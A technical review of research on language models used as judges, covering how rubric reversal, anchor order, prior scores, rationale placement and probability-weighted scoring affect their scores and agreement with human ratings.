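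A more detailed prompt can also make a judge stricter. In a separate task, the same ten models decided whether answers to very hard exam questions were right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. Their verdicts were correct 96.5% of the time on average, and the length of the prompt made little difference to their accuracy. But with the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the mistakes were wrong answers accepted as right, compared with 52.4% with the longest. For most answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the verdict of a large majority of the judges as the correct one, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would not appear in these figures.

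### Reversing the scale

The numbers in a rubric are only labels for descriptions of quality. If "excellent" is labelled 1 instead of 5, and the other labels change to match, a judge should still rate the same answer excellent. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this to test whether judges follow the descriptions or are influenced by the numbers.

They had each judge score the same answers with an ordinary rubric and a reversed one, then converted the reversed scores back:

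converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

Subtracting a score from 6 converts it from a reversed 1 to 5 rubric, where 1 is the best score, to the ordinary one. A judge that rates an answer as good but not excellent should give it a 4 with the ordinary rubric and a 2 with the reversed one, which converts to 4. If the judge gives a 4 both times, the reversed score converts to 2 and doesn't match the ordinary score.

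Some disagreement would occur even without the reversal, because a judge can give different scores to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the ordinary rubric twice and calculated

deficit = agreement between the two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary run and the converted run

where agreement means exact agreement. The results for two of the judges on SummEval show why the subtraction is necessary.

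| Judge | Two ordinary runs | Ordinary and converted runs | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |

The rounded figures for GPT-5.4 give 0.043, and the unrounded ones give 0.042. The reversal adds about 17 mismatches per 100 scores for Gemma-4-31B, which almost always repeats its own score when the rubric stays the same. It adds only about four for GPT-5.4, which varies more from run to run. Agreement after the reversal doesn't show this difference, because the two models look equally reliable by that measure alone.

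Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations and zero in the other. It exceeded 0.02, their threshold for a meaningful effect, in 30 combinations. On SummEval, it ranged from 0.027 for Qwen3.5-27B to 0.249 for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than the smaller Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks, so larger models were not always better.

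A large deficit doesn't necessarily mean that the ordinary scores are wrong. Text in which 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor is unusual, so a judge may revert to the usual meaning. The deficit also counts a change from 4 to 5 as heavily as a change from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o-mini's scores were just less stable under the reversed rubric. On part of SummEval, its scores matched 90.2% of the time when it repeated the scoring with the ordinary rubric, 86.6% when it did so with the reversed one, and 65.0% between the two rubrics, so instability explains only a small part of the gap.

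On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency (whether the summary agrees with the source article) and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that this is because a judge can check consistency against the article but has to form its own standard for coherence. Not all their results fit this explanation. On another benchmark, safety was among the most affected qualities even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

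Averaging a judge's scores from the ordinary and reversed rubrics can cancel a preference for high numbers, but not leniency. Suppose a judge tends to write numbers half a point too high, whatever they mean. An answer that deserves a 4 gets 4.5 on average with the ordinary rubric. With the reversed rubric it deserves a 2 and gets 2.5, which converts to 3.5, so the two scores average to the correct 4. If the judge instead overrates the answer's quality by half a point, it gives 4.5 with the ordinary rubric and 1.5 with the reversed one, which also converts to 4.5, so the average is still half a point too high.

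Averaging an ordinary run with a reversed one gave a higher rank correlation with human ratings than a single ordinary run in 13 of 14 tests, but usually by 0.02 or less. A second run in either direction can help, because averaging reduces noise and the half points break some ties. Kim and colleagues therefore compared this mixed average with the averages of two ordinary runs and of two reversed runs, for four judges on five benchmarks. The mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 combinations, so reversing the scale is more useful for testing a judge than for correcting its scores.

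### The order and labels of the anchors

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller change, listing the anchors from 5 down to 1 or in random order without altering what each score means. Other versions replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer labelled as deserving a 5. The table gives the flip rate for 2,780 responses in the BiGGen Bench dataset. The flip rate is the share of responses whose score differed from the one they received under an ordinary rubric with no reference answer.

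| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |

Across the study's four datasets, changes of order and label altered between 16% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores. Most of these scores changed only slightly. For example, when the anchors ran from 5 to 1, the GPT-4o scores that changed on BiGGen Bench moved by 1.2 points on average.

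These rates overstate the effect of the rubric because Li, Dou and colleagues did not subtract the score changes that repeating the same prompt would cause. When Kim and colleagues repeated the same prompt on SummEval at temperature zero, 2% of Gemma-4-31B's scores and 22% of gpt-oss-120B's changed. For a judge as unstable as gpt-oss-120B, a flip rate of 20% might have nothing to do with the order of the anchors.

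Agreement with human scores hardly changed. GPT-4o's Pearson correlation with them on BiGGen Bench was 0.615 with the ordinary rubric and between 0.606 and 0.630 with the four changes of order and label. A quarter of the scores can change without much effect on the correlation if the changes are small and some of them bring scores closer to the human ones.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying scores in descending order, or letters or Roman numerals as labels, because these sometimes improved the correlation with human ratings. But the gains were small and depended on the judge. On BiGGen Bench, Roman numerals slightly improved GPT-4o's correlation and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 0.585 to 0.563. Keeping the same order and labels throughout a project is more important, so that scores from different months remain comparable.

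The judges also tended to give particular scores. GPT-4o tended to give a 4, Mistral-Small-24B gave more 4s than the human raters did, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses. The overall mix of scores stayed much the same when the order or the labels changed, except with Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o still tended to choose the second-best level when it was labelled "B" or "iv", so its tendency is probably towards that level rather than the digit 4.

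### Where an anchor stands in the list

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats a list of anchors as a multiple-choice question, in which a model might favour the first or last option. This bias is hard to detect with an ordinary rubric that runs from 1 to 5. If a judge often picks the last anchor, it may favour that position, or the answers may deserve a 5.

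The researchers separated a judge's preference for a position from its preference for a score by showing each judge ten versions of the list of scores, in which every score appeared exactly twice in every position. A judge with no preference for a position picks each of the five positions 20% of the time, no matter how good the answers are. They tested six open-weight judges on four datasets. The table shows the results for three of the judges on SummEval.

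| Judge | Chose the first anchor | Chose the last anchor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The position a judge prefers in a list of scores depends on the model. Gemma-3-27B is most likely to choose the last position, which holds the highest score in a list from 1 to 5, so this order could inflate its scores. The same order could make GPT-OSS-20B's scores too low. This may be one reason why some judges are lenient and others severe with the same prompt.

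A five-point scale did fairly well in this test. The researchers repeated it with two, three, five and nine anchors, and the preference was weakest with three or five anchors for five of the six judges. They measured its strength with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete preference). Gemma-3-27B's value for the same two datasets was about 0.15 with five anchors and 0.22 with nine.

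Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Rewriting the list as ordinary prose made the preference about a fifth stronger. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third, more than any other change to the prompt.

Averaging scores over several orders improves correlation with human ratings more than repeating one order. Xu and colleagues found that averaging three different orders gave 70% of the improvement from averaging ten, and five gave 87%, while ten runs of the same order gave only 8%. Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones. The improvement was clear in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for judges with a strong preference, and the largest gain in correlation was 0.083. For a judge like GPT-OSS-120B, the extra calls may not be worth making.

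The top-ranked answer can change for many questions even when correlation rises only slightly. When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same question, averaging the scores across orders gave a different top answer from the ordinary order for 15% to 41% of questions. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position preference, yet its top answer still changed for 21% to 38% of questions, so position preference is not the only cause. Part of the difference may come from breaking ties, because an average of ten scores ties less often than a single whole number.

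### The order of the criteria

The order of the criteria also affects their scores when a judge rates them all in one reply. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of four criteria for SummEval and six for a set of stories, and asked for scores without justifications. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. A criterion's average score typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5 between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions, and the difference reached 0.80 for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval.

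Older models showed a similar dependence. Stureborg and colleagues found that when GPT-4 scored four qualities in one reply, its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores. In another test, GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed best with the experts' when coherence came first (a tau of 0.400) and less well when it came third or fourth (0.359 and 0.368).

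Two projects that score the same criteria in different orders could differ by half a point on one criterion because of the order alone. A developer who scores all the criteria together should at least keep their order fixed.

### Reference answers with a score attached

For every judge except Qwen3-8B, adding a reference answer scored 5 changed more scores than any change to the order or labels. A reference answer should change scores, because it gives the judge new information. Li, Dou and colleagues found that judges generally agreed with people better when they had such a reference. In one comparison, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.605 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.553 to 0.634 on another dataset, FLASK. Part of these gains may come from majority voting over three runs, which was used only for the scores with a reference.

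Reference answers with lower scores were less helpful. Li, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write answers that deserved a 1, 2, 3 or 4, and put one of them in the prompt with its score. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges then tended to give the answer they were judging a similar score. The researchers had noticed the same problem at work, when adding a single example of a 4 to the prompt for judging a financial assistant shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

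If a prompt has room for only one scored example, that example should therefore be a full-mark answer. In Zhang and colleagues' clock drawing test, however, examples at every score level made GPT-5 more accurate, perhaps because no single score stood out.

### An earlier score in the prompt

Some systems revise an answer until a judge accepts it. If the judge is given the record of earlier attempts, its prompt may include the previous score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether that score affects the next one. "Anchoring" is psychologists' term for the influence of a number someone has just seen, and is unrelated to the anchors in a rubric.

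The researchers wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 produce one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight models scored each answer from 0 to 5 many times. In some runs, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. In others, it also described the answer as a revision and included the attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was presented as genuine, but it was a random number below 4 and carried no information about the answer.

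| Judge | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 |

The drop was larger than chance would explain for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, although it was tiny for two of the others. The study involved more than 185,000 valid scores but only 20 answers, so the size of the effect on other answers is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.14 to −0.25. The drop averaged 0.05 points for code review and 0.28 to 0.34 points for the other three kinds of task.

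A drop of this size matters when a system has a pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, the share of answers passing fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1. A system that revises answers until they pass would put answers that were already good enough through more rounds of revision.

The prior score may not cause the whole drop, because the prompt also said the answer was a revision and gave the attempt number. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt said only that the answer was a revision, and 4.36 with the full history. The prior score made almost no difference for this answer, whether it was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's new score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score. All the prior scores were below 4, so the study didn't test whether a high one would inflate the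 next score.

A warning to disregard earlier scores helped on one task but not on another. On that summary, the history lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. The warning helped when GPT-4.1 sorted a company's marketing messages into three classes. On messages that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly, adding a false earlier label to the prompt reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the false label. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving earlier scores out of the prompt wherever the system allows it.

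## Asking for a written justification before the score

A judge prompt can ask for a rationale and then the number (rationale-first), the number and then a rationale (score-first), or the number alone (score-only). Developers who ask for the rationale first usually hope that it will make the scores more accurate. Researchers can test whether it changes the scores by running the same answers through different prompts, but they also need human ratings of those answers to tell whether the new scores are better. Some studies of output order collected no human ratings, so they can't show whether the scores improved.

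### How much the order changes the scores

An early experiment found large changes in scores. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, collected 25 sets of dialogues written by a language model, each with a known fault such as repetition or contradiction. Four versions of GPT rated every set ten times in each output format. Scores ran from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), so higher scores were harsher. The table gives the average scores for three of the models when the prompt included an output template.

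| Judge | Score-only | Score-first | Rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

GPT-4-0613 scored about two points lower when it wrote its reasons first. Asking for reasons after the score barely changed its scores, so the drop came from the order rather than the request alone. GPT-4-1106, released a few months later, gave low scores in every format, and the order had no such effect. Asking it for reasons after the score raised its average by almost a point when the prompt showed the template, but lowered it from 8.18 to 7.55 when the prompt showed a filled-in example instead.

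The prompt also contained five special rules, one of which told the judge to give more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. When the researchers removed these rules for one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the formats differed less. Writing the reasons first may therefore have helped the models apply the rules, although one set of dialogues is weak evidence. The harsher scores could well be better, since every set had real faults, but no person rated their severity.

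A written justification can also raise scores. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, a benchmark from October 2026, compares nine prompting strategies across four open-weight judges and 27 languages, with more than a million scores from 1 to 5. Most of the texts scored were reference answers, translations and summaries written by people. The ordinary prompt, labelled "zero-shot", asks for a score on each criterion, then an overall score, then a brief justification. Two other strategies ask for some justification before the overall score.

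- The chain-of-thought prompt tells the judge to work out what the task requires, score each criterion and explain the score, identify strengths and weaknesses, and only then give the overall score.
- The criterion-by-criterion prompt, modelled on an evaluation model called Prometheus, asks for a score and one sentence of justification for each criterion, followed by the overall score.

Chain-of-thought prompting gave the highest average scores of any strategy on summarisation, question answering and maths. The criterion-by-criterion prompt gave the lowest on question answering and maths. Asking for a justification before the overall score therefore does not consistently raise or lower a judge's scores.

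The effect can differ between criteria in the same task. On summaries, both prompts lowered the score for covering the main ideas to about 3.0, compared with 3.5 to 3.8 under the ordinary prompt, although chain-of-thought produced the highest overall scores. A judge may detect more omissions when it has to explain its coverage score. Reference summaries can leave out important points, so the lower scores may be fairer, but nobody rated these references by hand.

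Part of chain-of-thought's lead over the ordinary prompt comes from one judge, Gemma 3 27B. It averaged only 2.29 on question answering with the ordinary prompt, far below the other judges, even though it was scoring reference answers. Its scores were in line with theirs under every other strategy, including several that also put the score before the justification, so writing the justification first can't be what corrected them.

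The choice of judge affected scores much more than the choice of strategy. Across all tasks, the judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores (η² = 0.087) and the strategy for 1.2% (η² = 0.012). The interaction between them, or how much a strategy's effect depended on the judge, accounted for 5.6% (η² = 0.056).

| Task | Judge | Strategy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.438 | 0.057 | 0.165 |
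| Question answering | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.247 |
| Maths | 0.222 | 0.036 | 0.297 |

In all three tasks, the interaction was several times as large as the average effect of the strategy. A prompt that makes one judge stricter may make another more lenient, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another. These figures cover all nine strategies, some of which changed the language of the prompt, so they do not isolate the effect of a rationale.

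Using reference answers left little room for average scores to differ between strategies, since the averages were above 4.5 on question answering and on translations from reference sets. When the judges scored translations and summaries from real systems instead, Qwen2.5-32B's average fell from 4.42 to 3.35 and the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.61 to 1.03.

Chain-of-thought also appears to make scores much more uniform across languages. In the benchmark, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the language averages divided by their mean) was 0.036 for chain-of-thought and 0.135 for the ordinary prompt. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers didn't run chain-of-thought on translation, where scores varied most between languages. On summarisation alone, the figures were 0.021 and 0.031.

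### Whether the scores come closer to human ratings

In 2023, Chiang and Lee tested how the output format affects a judge's agreement with human ratings. They used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and averaged 20 outputs for each text. Besides the three usual formats, they tried a free reply, where the prompt asked for a rating on a numbered scale but didn't restrict the form of the answer. The table shows the Pearson correlations between the judge's scores and the human ratings.

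| Criterion | Score-only | Free reply | Score-first | Rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
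| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Topical-Chat: use of supplied facts | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.487 | 0.517 | 0.563 |

Both formats with an explanation did better than score-only on every criterion. Chiang and Lee concluded that developers should always ask for an explanation, but found neither order significantly better. Rationale-first has the higher Pearson correlation on seven of the eight criteria, but its average Kendall's tau on SummEval is 0.356, compared with 0.358 for score-first. For Topical-Chat, the paper prints the same four values of tau for both orders, probably by mistake.

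Some of the apparent benefit of an explanation may come from dropping the words "score only" from the prompt. Most of the free replies contained just a number, like the score-only replies, yet their average correlation was 0.487 instead of 0.394. That difference is about three-quarters of the gain from score-only to score-first.

Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones, but they did not test this. They also added evaluation steps that the model had written in advance to the score-only prompt. This raised the correlation with human ratings on three SummEval criteria, lowered it on fluency, and did not help on Topical-Chat. The steps often only paraphrased the instructions and, unlike a rationale, contained nothing about the text being rated.

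*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer advantage for asking for the rationale first, but with a very weak judge. Falcon-7b-instruct rated conversations between users and an automated assistant from 1 to 5, using internal Amazon data that included human ratings. Rationale-first did better than score-first on 12 of 14 measures. Its Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.23, compared with 0.10 for score-first.

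The 14 measures all come from the same two sets of scores, so they aren't independent evidence. Most of them depend on whether a score counts as unsatisfactory (3 or less) or satisfactory (4 or 5). With the score-first prompt, the judge marked almost every conversation as unsatisfactory and recognised only 1% of the satisfactory ones. It was right 59% of the time because 59% of the conversations were unsatisfactory. With the rationale-first prompt, it was right 67% of the time. But that prompt also named four things to analyse, including the user's goal and feedback, which the score-first prompt left out. The extra guidance may have helped as much as the order.

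A newer study, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. The researchers tested ways of making a model write about a chosen concept, such as carrots. Their judge, OLMo2-32B, scored the texts from 0 to 2 for fluency, presence of the concept and relevance to the instruction. They took their prompts from earlier work that asked for an explanation before the score. When they put the score first, the judge agreed better with their own ratings. They report no figures for the explanation-first version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

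The new order also let the researchers stop the model after about 10 tokens instead of 150, because they needed only the scores. The judge therefore never had to write the explanation that the prompt requested.

These were mostly simple judgements. A judge can check whether a text mentions carrots without writing about it first, and a rationale gives it an extra chance to make a mistake. The judge did worst on relevance to the instruction, where a rationale might have been more useful. The rubric reserved a 1 for texts that only commented on the instruction or restated it in more detail. For example, when the instruction was "Explain a belief", some texts only defined belief. The judge gave a 2 to 176 texts that the researchers gave a 1, most of them of this kind. Writing out which rule applied might have prevented some of these errors, but the researchers do not compare the two orders on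 this criterion.

The October benchmark also offers little support for a general rule, because chain-of-thought prompts did not consistently produce the best agreement with human ratings. The highest average correlation with those ratings, 0.483, came from a prompt that gave the judge a professional role, such as translator, and asked for the score before the justification. Two of the three datasets with human ratings were translations, for which the researchers did not use chain-of-thought, so only SummEval could test it against people. Narayanan found that results on SummEval also depend heavily on whether the judge is compared with the dataset's experts or its crowdworkers.

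The studies with human ratings therefore reach different conclusions about whether the justification should come before or after the score. In the older results, some explanation worked better than none, but the models tested are now several generations old. To find out which order suits a particular judge, a developer has to try both on answers that humans have rated. The chosen order should then stay fixed throughout the project, like the order of the anchors.

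### Explanations and consistent verdicts

A study without human ratings can still test whether explanations make a judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test built from 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were closer in quality. The judge compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted how often its verdict on a pair changed with the order.

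In the main experiment, the judges wrote a detailed explanation before each verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent, with mismatches in 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones. When the researchers asked for the verdict alone, most judges became less consistent on the easy questions. On the hard ones, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved slightly.

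Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation more than strong ones do. Their results don't fully support this. With explanations, Qwen3-30B, the supposedly weaker model, was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3, with mismatches in 41.3% of the hard pairs compared with 46.7%. DeepSeek-V3's consistency may have dropped less without explanations because it was already lower with them.

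The researchers also had each judge score single answers, which is closer to ordinary scoring from 1 to 5. Each answer received two scores, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. Removing explanations generally made the two methods agree less on the easy questions. On the hard questions, many weaker models got substantially worse, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved a little.

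A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself in this test. Across 13 models, the more consistent judges tended to make fewer errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9, so consistency is a reasonable guide to which model judges better. But this doesn't establish that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

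Mismatches also fell by 16.1% when the judge first wrote a rubric for the question and then used it for every pair. Feng and colleagues argue that without a fixed rubric, judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. The same could happen in pointwise scoring even when the judge writes a rationale for each answer, because it may stress completeness in one and style in another. A fixed rubric for each question could reduce this variation.

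### How a rationale can help or mislead a judge

Writing a rationale first gives the judge a chance to find errors before it chooses a score. It can also help the judge apply the anchors. If a 3 for accuracy means the main claim is true but a supporting detail is wrong, a judge that has just written "the treaty is real, but the date is wrong" has a comment that closely matches the description of a 3. But a rationale can also repeat an error from the answer instead of catching it, as GPT-4's working sometimes did in the maths test by Zheng and colleagues.

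The benefit depends on how often the rationale finds the error. The probability that a rationale-first judge gives the score s is

P(s | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(s | prompt, r)

where the sum runs over all the rationales r that the judge might write. Suppose an answer deserves a 3 because of a wrong date. If the rationale mentions the date, the judge gives a 3, and if not, it gives a 5. Suppose also that a score-only judge always gives this answer a 4, which is one point too high. If the rationale catches the error 70% of the time, the average error of the rationale-first judge is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 points, which is better than score-only. If it catches the error only 40% of the time, the average error is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 points, which is worse. The two methods break even at 50%.

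In this example, the rationale-first judge also gives a 3 in some runs and a 5 in others, and after writing each rationale, it puts almost all of its probability on one score. Running the judge several times and averaging the scores shows how much the score depends on which rationale it wrote.

A rationale can mislead a judge even when it contains no false statement. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, showed how strongly an argument can move a rating without adding any evidence. They took 100 everyday questions from two datasets, with one correct and one wrong answer to each. People and 17 language models rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with no argument, an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments.

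One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom. The argument for this answer was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms. The raters learned nothing about the person in the question from either argument.

The table shows the results for Social IQA, a dataset about social situations. The gap is the average rating of the correct answers minus the average rating of the wrong ones.

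| Raters | Change with argument for | Change with argument against | Gap, no argument | Gap, argument for | Gap, argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.10 | −0.94 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Eight OpenAI models | +0.57 | −1.22 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Nine other models | +0.62 | −0.77 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Arguments against an answer had a larger effect than arguments for it, lowering the OpenAI models' ratings by more than a full point on average. Both kinds of argument also made good answers harder to tell from bad ones by narrowing the gap between their ratings. Arguments for an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers more than those of correct ones, and arguments against lowered the ratings of correct answers more than those of wrong ones. The limits of the scale explain part of this, since an answer already rated near 5 can't rise much. Giving both arguments together did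 not restore the gap, which was 1.0 for people and for the OpenAI models and 0.5 for the others. The gap also shrank in every group on the second dataset, CommonsenseQA.

A judge that begins its rationale with criticism or praise could push its own score down or up in the same way. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because GPT-4o was told to argue for one side, whereas a judge can normally weigh strengths and weaknesses. The raters also read someone else's argument instead of writing their own.

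Palta and colleagues suspect that the OpenAI models were more easily swayed because an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote the arguments. If so, a judge may be especially receptive to its own rationale. However, the difference appeared only with arguments against an answer, since arguments for an answer swayed both groups of models about equally.

The length of an argument had almost no relation to the size of the change. Asking a judge for a shorter rationale may therefore do little to reduce the influence of one-sided arguments. Requiring the judge to quote evidence from the answer for each point is more promising, because a person or a program can check the quotations.

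### Judges that reason before they answer

A judge model that reasons before its visible reply will reason before scoring even if the prompt asks for the score before the rationale, or for the score alone. It can use that reasoning to look for errors and compare the answer with the anchors.

Asking for a written justification could still affect the score, because the request may change what the model reasons about, for instance by making it consider each criterion. The request also matters more when the model reasons only briefly or when a developer has turned reasoning off to save money.

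SAGE offers some evidence that reasoning makes judges more consistent. gpt-oss-120b has three levels of reasoning effort, and its verdicts became more consistent as the level rose, although Feng and colleagues describe the gain from deeper reasoning as minor. Two other judges in their study, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, were built from the same base model, but only R1 had extensive training in reasoning.

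| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched verdicts, easy questions | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Mismatched verdicts, hard questions | 39.6% | 46.7% |
| Single scores agree with direct comparison, easy | 67.9% | 53.1% |
| Single scores agree with direct comparison, hard | 35.1% | 20.2% |

R1 was more consistent on all four measures, even though both models wrote an explanation before each verdict. The two models also differ in other training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Reasoning doesn't guarantee a better judge either. A version of Qwen3-235B without a separate reasoning stage had fewer mismatches than R1 on both sets of questions.

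Reasoning might also protect a judge from a one-sided argument, because the model can look for objections before it gives a rating. Palta and colleagues included two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, but their main results average these with six other OpenAI models, so they don't show whether reasoning had this effect.

None of these studies compares rationale-first, score-first and score-only formats on a reasoning model and checks the scores against human ratings. A developer can do this on a fairly small scale by having the same judge score the same human-rated answers in all three formats, once with little or no reasoning and once with a lot. All the prompts should contain the same rubric and the same list of things to check. Otherwise the format with more guidance may do better for that reason alone, as may have happened in the study by Jia and colleagues. Each prompt also needs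 a repeat run as a baseline.

If the format matters only when reasoning is off, the model's own reasoning probably serves the same purpose as the rationale, and score-only is the better choice because it generates less text. If rationale-first still reduces the error with reasoning on, the extra text is worthwhile. The test should report bias and correlation separately, since a rationale may improve one and not the other.

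### Whether a rationale shows why the judge gave the score

A rationale written after the score can't have caused it, and may not match it. Jia and colleagues examined failures and found that scores did not always match their rationales when the score came first, but consistently matched them when the rationale came first.

A justification can match its score without fully explaining it. In the dialogue experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4-0613 gave similar reasons whether it wrote them before or after the score, but its average score was 3.26 in one order and 5.34 in the other. The reasons named the faults in the dialogues but did not determine how many points to deduct for each, so a person who read only the reasons could not have told which score went with them.

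A rationale that covers only the quality of the answer won't show whether other things in the prompt affected the score, such as the order of the anchors or a score from an earlier attempt. If the judge is a reasoning model, the visible rationale may also leave out whatever decided the score during the reasoning.

Researchers can test whether a stated reason affected the score by removing or changing it. If a rationale mentions a wrong date and ends in a 3, they can delete that sentence, have the judge continue from the edited text, and see whether the score rises. If it stays at 3, the date was probably not the deciding reason. Palta and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, replacing one argument with its opposite. The ratings changed, so the arguments affected the ratings despite containing no new facts about the question.

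A rationale is more useful as a list of claims to check than as an account of how the judge reached its score. For example, if a rationale includes the claim that a date in the response is wrong, a person can look up the date. If the date is right, the score is suspect, however the judge reached it.

People who rate answers to check a judge should see neither its rationale nor its scores first. Arguments against an answer lowered people's average ratings by 0.94 points on Social IQA and 0.76 on CommonsenseQA. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious made people doubt it. Raters who read the judge's rationale before scoring could therefore move towards its verdict or away from it.

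## Reading the score from the model's probabilities

A printed score doesn't show how probable the other scores were. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

At temperature zero, the judge prints a 4 for both answers, so they tie. But a 5 is more probable than a 3 for answer A, and the reverse is true for answer B. The expected score keeps this difference by averaging the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced the formula for language-model judges:

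expected score = Σₛ s × P(s)

For answer A, that is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3, or 4.2. The same formula works on longer scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score answers from 0 to 100. In its example, a judge gives "30" a probability of 0.6 and "40" a probability of 0.4, so the score is 34.

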